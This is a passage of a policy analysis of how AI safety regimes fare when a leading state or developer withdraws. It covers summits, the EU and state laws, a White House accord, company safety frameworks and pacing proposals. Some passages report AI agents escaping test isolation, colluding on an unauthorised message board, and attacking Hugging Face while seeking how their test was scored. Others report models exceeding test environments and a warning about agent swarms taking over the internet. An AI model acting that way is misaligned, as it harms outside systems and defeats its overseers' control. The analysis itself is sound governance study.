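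The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when each company was compared only with its own past record. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give three reasons why this result is inconclusive. Few companies joined or left during the period, so there was little to compare. The production data were also unreliable, since a plant whose output had dropped by a fifth might report the figure as 0.8, 8 or 80. And companies that found it hard to reduce pollution may have joined to get help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this and still found no benefit. In some of their estimates, members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 per cent higher than that of comparable plants, relative to plant size.

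The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates show a benefit from membership.

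The most likely explanation is that an explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company, whereas slightly higher emissions at one plant attract little attention. Barnett and King's study of share prices supports this. Before Bhopal, an accident at one company cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent, so the members had a strong shared interest in preventing accidents when they set up the programme. After the programme began, an accident cost the other companies almost nothing. If investors stop blaming the whole industry for one company's accident, the other companies have less reason to police it.

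King and Lenox proposed that outside inspection might fix the programme, and the association began requiring independent certification in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but if the rules set no limit on pollution, the company can pass without polluting less. An AI company could likewise pass an audit of its safety policy if the policy set no limits on what it could release.

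A company's size affected whether it joined much more than how it behaved as a member. King and Lenox cite Du Pont as a company so large that improving the industry's reputation was worth paying for even if others free rode. Larger and better-known companies were indeed more likely to join, but so were companies that polluted more than their peers, and Du Pont had no way to make them improve.

### When one producer can punish the rest

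In some cartels a dominant producer has that power. A cartel is an agreement among sellers to keep prices high, usually by limiting output. Cartels work against the public, but their members face the same temptation to cheat as members of any restraint regime. Suppose a large producer sells 60 tonnes of a mineral and four small ones sell 10 tonnes each, at a price of 100 per tonne. If one small producer secretly doubles its output, the price drops to 90. The cheater's income rises from 1,000 to 1,800, while the large producer's falls from 6,000 to 5,400.

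Suppose the large producer responds by raising its own output to 90 tonnes, which pushes the price down to 40. The cheater then earns 800, less than when it was honest. The large producer earns 3,600, which is 1,800 less than if it had tolerated the cheating. If the cheater gives in after one round, the large producer gets back 600 a round and recovers its loss in three. A small producer couldn't make this threat, because it has too little spare capacity to move the price.

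In 1981 Zaire stopped selling its diamonds through De Beers, which dominated the diamond trade for most of the twentieth century, and turned to independent dealers. De Beers released similar stones from its stockpile, the price of Zaire's diamonds fell sharply, and Zaire returned to De Beers in 1983.

The price of potash, a fertiliser ingredient, fell after a dominant producer left a joint sales agreement in 2013. Until then, the Russian company Uralkali and the state producer of Belarus had sold their potash through a joint company that handled about two fifths of world exports. In July Uralkali accused its partner of selling outside the joint company, left, and announced that it would produce at full capacity. The price China paid fell from 400 dollars a tonne to 305 by the following January. The North American producers kept their own joint sales company, but without Uralkali's restraint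 they couldn't hold prices up and had to accept the same lower price from China.

A dominant producer usually has the most to lose from such a collapse, because it sells the most at the higher price. This makes it a natural enforcer, and Uralkali left only when it believed enforcement had failed. The leading AI developer would be in nearly the opposite position under a limit on capability, since it could gain more than anyone by breaking it. The leader also couldn't punish cheating by flooding the market, because releasing stronger models of its own would create the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

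### Pressure from outside

A dominant firm kept the other members in line only in the cartels, and only for as long as it chose to. INPO's members stayed for reasons that no single operator controlled, namely insurance, the regulator and the fear of another Three Mile Island. If the largest operator had left, the others would still have faced all three. The platforms that stayed in the disinformation code after Twitter left also knew that binding law was coming and would apply to all of them.

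An AI safety regime would therefore probably hold up better after its leader's exit if developers that left lost their insurance or their access to a large market than if the regime depended on the leader's example. The Responsible Care results suggest that it would also need rules about outcomes, since companies otherwise have little reason to do more than remain members.

Outside support has its own weakness, because a government that can push companies into a regime can also push them out. American regulation backed INPO, but threats from American officials helped drive members out of the climate alliances. Support from several governments would reduce this danger somewhat. European law still bound X after its owner became an ally of the American president, though only in its European business. A developer that cared more about its lead than about European customers could leave that market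 and keep building its models elsewhere.

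## The record of government-led AI safety arrangements

Governments have worked together on AI safety only since late 2023, and in early 2025 the United States gave up much of its role. This is the closest example in AI of a leading state's exit, but it was partial because the United States stayed in several of the arrangements and most leading developers remained American companies.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

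Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They also backed a shared scientific report on the risks. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test models.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the third. Each company would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed, but by late 2025 only 12 of them had published a framework. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed in Seoul to link their testing institutes in a network. The United States chaired the network's first meeting,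 in San Francisco in November 2024.

Britain had started the series and did much of the organising, so the United States wasn't the only leader. But no other member could replace the United States' legal authority over most of the leading developers.

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration at the Paris AI summit, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, complaining that the declaration was vague about global governance and contained too little about national security. Britain may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the new administration,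 so we can't tell whether it was following the American example.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days, and in June 2025 the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Michael Kratsios led the American delegation to the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where he spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The delegation also came to promote American AI exports. The United States still signed the closing declaration, along with China and dozens of other countries, probably because its measures were voluntary. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027.

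The summits have continued, but their hosts have changed the purpose. The first was called a "Safety" summit, the Paris one an "Action" summit, and the New Delhi one an "Impact" summit. Krasner would probably call this a change of regime, since the principles changed. But France had chosen its broader agenda before Trump won the election, so the American change of policy can't be the only cause.

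### Reports and tests without an American chair

The International AI Safety Report has continued without American support. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and Britain provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 contributing experts. The United States declined to back the second edition, but about 30 other countries and international organisations did. American backing had given the report some authority, but the work needed only researchers and a modest budget, which others could supply.

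The United Nations has created new AI bodies over American objections. In February 2026 its General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva that July (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Keohane expected creating institutions to be the hard part once a hegemon declines. These bodies are only slight evidence against him, because a panel that writes reports and a forum for discussion are among the easiest things for governments to create.

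The network of institutes also survived. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator and the United States still a member. The new name describes a technical group that compares ways of testing models, which an administration hostile to global governance could accept more easily. As with the Pacific trade agreement, removing what one party disliked made it easier for that party to stay or return.

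Britain's institute has continued to test frontier models, including American ones, by agreement with their developers. No law obliges a company to give it access, so its work depends on American companies cooperating and on their government not forbidding it. Britain can't remove that weakness by spending more, though its latest budget put a further £500 million into model testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). In November the institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

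Testing inside the United States grew after the country stopped leading abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first voluntary agreements with the American institute in August 2024. CAISI, the institute's successor, has since added other companies, and Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports that CAISI's agreements now cover the developers of every frontier model in wide commercial use. CAISI can examine models before release and receive information afterwards. A government can therefore stop leading a regime and still keep or expand its useful work at home.

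### Law in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act doesn't depend on American consent. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

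A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still bound by the act, just as Twitter was still bound by the Digital Services Act after it left the disinformation code. They have to show compliance in another way.

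European governments can still weaken the law themselves. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, after complaints from European as well as American companies. The proposal left the duties for frontier models largely unchanged. Those duties matter most here, and their enforcement has barely begun.

Some American states passed AI safety laws when the federal government didn't. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protects staff who report dangers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small amount for a large developer. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so more efficient training could take capable models outside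 its scope. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, that gives companies 72 hours to report incidents.

The states face a danger that no member of the classic regimes faced, because the leader that stepped back, the federal government, has legal authority over them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A proposed federal framework would override those laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary in a database of AI policies. If Congress adopted that proposal, the federal government would be preventing the states from filling the gap it left.

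### The White House returns

The U.S. government became more cautious about AI in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, contrasts two directives from that month with the relatively free hand companies had enjoyed before. One was an executive order on AI security, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls light-touch in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing a frontier model.

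The White House met the deadline but wouldn't reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. American allies were also waiting to find out (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the arrangement works like a licensing system, in which the president decides when companies may release their models and who gets early access. If so, the American government has more control over frontier models than any international body has had. But foreign governments can't follow rules they haven't seen, so secrecy makes the framework less useful as a basis for a wider regime.

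On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

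1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure that models don't break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
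4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law, but promised to carry them out regardless. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Mascellino also connects the clause about breaking into systems with recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had gone beyond their test environments.

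A White House task force adopted its charter in October 2026 (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and agreed the first deadlines with participating AI companies on 3 December. The companies have until 31 December to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), and board reviews are also due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company that misses the dates still faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

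The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have agreed on common standards. Until they agree, an auditor can check a company only against that company's own rules, as in Responsible Care. Since the auditors report to each company's board, the signatories also learn little about each other from the accord. A company that suspected a rival of neglecting its controls would have no right under the four layers to see the rival's audit.

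The accord would probably survive the departure of the leading developer, mainly because it requires little of the others. Each company builds its own controls, and none promises to slow down. If Anthropic or OpenAI left, Google could keep its auditor at the same cost. The government's exit might matter more. A later president could ignore a document that Trump signed, and the task force that sets the deadlines could stop meeting.

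### A domestic substitute with some foreign benefits

One could reasonably call the accord renewed leadership. The White House brought together most of the frontier companies, including Meta and xAI, which had resisted some or all of Europe's code. The companies sell their models abroad, so foreign users also benefit from better controls. And the American government can convene six chief executives at short notice, which Britain or France probably can't.

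No other government signed the White House's accord with the AI industry or has a role in it, though foreign governments can free ride on the controls. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance presented the policy as working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which describes a relationship between Washington and its own industry.

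On 9 November 2026 nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed a new Paris Declaration on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists neither the United States nor China as a signatory. That same month the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse, as Combs reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Only Britain and Japan signed both. The United States can evidently still organise other countries around AI when it wants to. In Kindleberger's terms, it has the ability to lead on safety but not the willingness, and the accord looks more like a domestic substitute for that leadership than a return to it.

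Two of the accord's six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the Paris Declaration, though their government did not. They and the other developers promised to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate and keep the means to shut down their models, even during training. A leading state can therefore leave an arrangement without its leading developers leaving too. The classic cases of trade and money had no equivalent, because the United States couldn't leave the gold system and keep its gold in it.

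### Who might take second place

The Paris Declaration is an early attempt by middle-sized powers to act as a k-group. Its signatories plan common evaluation methods, a public store of testing tools and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. These are all forms of provision, which is within the signatories' means. The declaration is open to new endorsements (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). But the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Many of the promises also include qualifiers, such as "where appropriate" or "consistent with existing practices", that give signatories a way out.

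Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check the developers, and AI serves the public good. Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's help and pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind directly. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that in September he presented Britain as an honest broker.

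The G20 is the right group to agree a limit on frontier AI because it includes both the United States and China, but their membership also makes agreement difficult. It works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or reduce it to generalities. Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, it may have spent a year or more and have neither an agreement nor a law. Japan went ahead with the Pacific trade agreement without the Americans, but Britain couldn't do the same with the compact, because it and its partners can't restrain frontier models that other countries' companies build.

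China could restrain some developers. It is home to the strongest ones outside the United States and already regulates public AI services. It plans further legislation, although a general AI law has been on and off its agenda since 2023. Domestic law would bind Chinese companies whatever Washington did, but American developers would treat it as a reason to slow down only if they could check that those companies obeyed it. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. It may win support for the organization from countries that feel neglected by the United States, but it would then be leading states with few frontier models of their own.

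An incident hotline between the United States and China has a narrower purpose. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, American officials could quickly explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. Even rivals have reason to keep such a line working, because both would gain and neither would have to slow its AI development or open its data centres to inspection. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 has outlasted most of their arms treaties. However, a two-country hotline would end if either country withdrew, and while it can limit the damage from an incident, it does little to prevent one.

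### Survival so far

| Arrangement | American position since 2025 | Does it still exist? | Do members comply? | Does it lower risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summits | Attends but rejects global governance | Yes, with a broader agenda | Partly; 12 of 20 companies published frameworks | Probably little |
| Scientific report | Withdrew its backing | Yes | No duties to comply with | Indirectly, if governments use it |
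| Network of institutes | Member, no longer chair | Yes, under a new name | Voluntary work continues | Probably some |
| European law | Outside it; American companies are bound | Yes | Too early to judge | Possibly |
| State laws | Federal government wants to override them | Yes | Too early to judge | Possibly |
| White House Accord | Created it | Yes, since September 2026 | First deadline is 31 December | Unknown |

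Every arrangement passes the first test, but less than two years have passed since the United States changed its policy. The banking alliance would have passed the same test a few months before it closed. The arrangements that lasted were also mostly easy to maintain or already written into law. None had limited how fast AI could improve, so the record includes no case of a government-led restraint regime losing its leader.

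Compliance is hard to separate from what companies would have done anyway. A developer that tests its models for hacking skills may be obeying European law, keeping a promise made in Seoul, protecting its reputation or trying to avoid a lawsuit. The summer's incidents gave developers another reason to test. Those incidents may also explain the Paris Declaration and the White House Accord better than any resilience in the earlier arrangements, since a frightening accident can revive cooperation whether or not the old regime still functioned.

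The effect on risk is even less certain because the models changed so much. The public could be in more danger in 2026 than in 2024 even if a testing institute did better work, because the systems it tested were far more capable. No one can tell how these two years would have gone if the United States had kept the chair, since Britain, France and India were changing their own priorities at the same time. The leading American developers also kept working with foreign testers throughout the period, so we can infer little from their government's retreat about what would happen if one of those companies left.

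## The record of developer-led AI safety commitments

Some companies had written safety frameworks before they were asked to at the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a draft Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. Companies have been making safety promises for about as long as governments have. Anthropic has since withdrawn one of the most important company promises.

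### Safety policies with a way out

The policies work in roughly the same way. A company names a capability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as guiding someone with little training through building a biological weapon. It lists the safeguards it would need before releasing such a model, or in some cases before developing it further. These usually include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The company tests its models as it trains them, and if one develops the capability before the safeguards are ready, the company has to wait.

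The policies came to resemble each other because staff moved between companies, the Seoul commitments gave every company the same outline, and European and Californian law later required similar documents. The resemblance is therefore only weak evidence that rivals copied Anthropic, whose policy came first.

The companies also made their commitments partly conditional on what their competitors did. Anthropic said in a footnote to its October 2024 version that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge this publicly and to press the American government for regulation. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 version that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to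 adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to the danger.

These matching clauses work a little like threats in a repeated game, since a company that drops its safeguards can expect to lose the benefit of its rivals' caution. But any frontier developer can trigger them, including one in fifth place. Suppose a careless company's release creates a 5 per cent yearly chance of a terrible attack, and each further unguarded model adds one percentage point. Each of four other companies could truthfully argue that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk, but if all four did so, the risk would rise to 9 per cent.

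### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the third version of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic extended the reasoning of that footnote to its promise to pause. It no longer committed to stop alone if its safeguards weren't ready. According to Time's report that day, it still promised to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic would thus bear the burden only when it led, as Kindleberger might have wanted, but it would decide for itself whether it was leading.

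Anthropic replaced its old promise of restraint largely with promises to build and publish things, including regular risk reports and a public roadmap of goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such goal, set in February, to build an internal method for breaking through the company's own biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to work at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The company had until January 2027 and finished in October 2026. This work is useful, but it is provision rather than restraint.

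The risk reports gave outsiders something to check. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of the February report on AI systems that automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the report.

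There is no sign that rivals responded with a run of exits like the one at the banking alliance. They had less to abandon, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their own escape clauses a year earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the risks from AI agents inside their companies from 16 February to 16 March. The companies had agreed to it before Anthropic changed its policy, so their participation shows only that they didn't pull out.

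Anthropic's change was an exit, but it is a poor test of what happens when a leader leaves, because several companies were close to the lead in capability in February 2026 and none had been holding back because of Anthropic's promise. In Fang and Zhang's terms, Anthropic probably had a stronger claim to leadership on safety than on capability. Its example may still have made it easier for others to treat such promises as temporary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

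### From Hugging Face to the pacing essays

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. In effect, people who ran the leading developers were asking a stronger actor to build the means to slow down together, which they couldn't easily build among themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

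Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

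On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. From 20 September to 1 October it also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

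The pauses show that a leading developer will stop without waiting for its rivals when its own systems go wrong, at least for a couple of weeks. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when to restart, and it was fixing a problem that threatened OpenAI itself. A promise to slow down when everyone's models are improving too fast would be much harder for a company to keep.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made that broader argument in September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he thought a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because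 nobody could learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of 2023, but that by 2026 an extra year or two would give researchers plenty to study.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on standards and speed with their governments' help. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the other two depended on other companies and governments.

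That month, the heads of the other big laboratories endorsed the general idea of slowing down. Their support committed them to little, since none had yet named a speed or a date, but it made it harder for any of them to argue later that slowing down was absurd.

### Two weeks and six weeks

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two measures that Amodei reported in his second essay, on 30 November. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company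 had paused the general release of new advanced models.

The 14-day wait is the only one of these commitments aimed directly at recursive self-improvement, and it is small. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every 90 days and each one made its research 20 per cent faster than the last, researchers using the old model during the wait would lose 20 per cent of 14 days, or a little under three days' work per model. If each new model doubled their speed, they would lose 14 days' work. Lotz reports that Amodei regards the wait as an experiment and a first step, which seems fair.

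American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei points out, which makes a six-week delay a larger sacrifice. But a company that delays pretraining can use some of the same chips and staff to improve the models it already has. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns, because large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons.

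Anthropic took these steps although no one had promised to match them, which counts against the models' simplest prediction, that no developer will slow down alone. Slowing down alone is still consistent with the models if the leader loses little by it or gains something else, such as trust from customers and legislators. By late November, Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public and was asking Congress for a law.

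Anthropic may adopt a more formal policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a framework for the pace of development as well as the safety of individual models. If that framework limits Anthropic regardless of what its rivals do, it will restore part of what the company removed in February.

### A limit on how well models predict

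The most specific proposal for a common limit came from OpenAI. Developers train a model to predict text before they train it to hold a conversation. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity, so the two rise and fall together. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

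*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives perplexity figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The figures suggest why he thought this was urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The sample is small, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is partly an artefact of the measurement.

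A limit based on loss has an advantage over the caps on computing power that Finke examined, because a more efficient training method will usually produce a lower loss and so still fall under the limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it measures only pretraining and is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

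A limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Kaplan's other objection, as Lorica summarises it, is that companies could use the waiting time to look for better ways to train models, then jump ahead as soon as the limit rose. Mowshowitz reads the published graph as showing that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On that reading, a limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of the company's progress up to late 2025.

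Pachocki had anticipated some of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the four difficulties he named: scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure. They say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and because it would predict ordinary text badly, its score could make it look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a larger scheme.

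A leading developer could abandon the purpose of a limit on pretraining loss without breaking the limit. It could keep its pretraining loss at the promised level, put all its resources into reinforcement learning and move steadily ahead. Its rivals would have to decide whether that counted as leaving the regime. A second limit on measured capabilities would help, although companies can game those tests too.

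The exchange is a better sign for cooperation than the proposal. Pachocki linked his decision to publish to Amodei's September essay, and admitted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Neither company stayed in the lead throughout, which fits Güth and colleagues' finding that groups did about as well when the players took turns going first. But publishing figures is much easier than stopping when they reach a certain level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, teams take more risks when they learn that a rival is close, so this openness could do harm if no limit follows.

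### Pulling rivals up and pushing them on

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his theory of why a leader matters the "Race to the Top". In this theory, a careful AI developer publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff and customers, which gives others a reason to imitate it. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies nearly always became much more interested in that practice.

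Amodei argues that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it has more power to raise the others' standards, and that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead to do what it thought right. This is close to a developer's version of hegemonic stability theory. Like Kindleberger's stabiliser, the leader bears more than its share of the burden and everyone benefits.

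But he also acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Kindleberger's Britain did not have this problem, because its emergency lending did not cause the next panic. The work that gives a leading AI developer influence also adds to the danger, because every stronger model it builds shows rivals what is possible and gives them a target to match.

A leader's exit can weaken one of the two effects more than the other. If the leading developer abandons its safety practices but keeps building the best models, its rivals lose the good example but still face pressure to catch up. If it keeps those practices but falls behind, the pressure eases and it can still set an example, though a somewhat weaker one. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

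Mowshowitz argues from that concession that if Anthropic can influence other developers from second place, it has less need to be first, and that by trying to be first it encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence. He also thinks the "top" Anthropic has reached is nowhere near high enough. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. This is a reason to stay near the frontier, but it doesn't establish how far ahead Anthropic needs to be.

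Amodei's account of companies copying safety practices to compete for recruits is plausible but limited. If a practice attracts recruits, companies would have a reason to keep it even if the leader dropped it. Slowing down doesn't offer the same hiring advantage, except with recruits who care more about caution than about working on the strongest models. Amodei is also recalling his own company's successes and doesn't count the practices that nobody copied.

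Other critics doubt the company more than the theory. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change of policy. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and people with such different aims can agree that a company is inconsistent without agreeing on what it should do.

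Anthropic's second essay, published twelve days later, presented the delays as evidence that the company was willing to make sacrifices for its principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls it a step in the right direction but far too small. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research immediately, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

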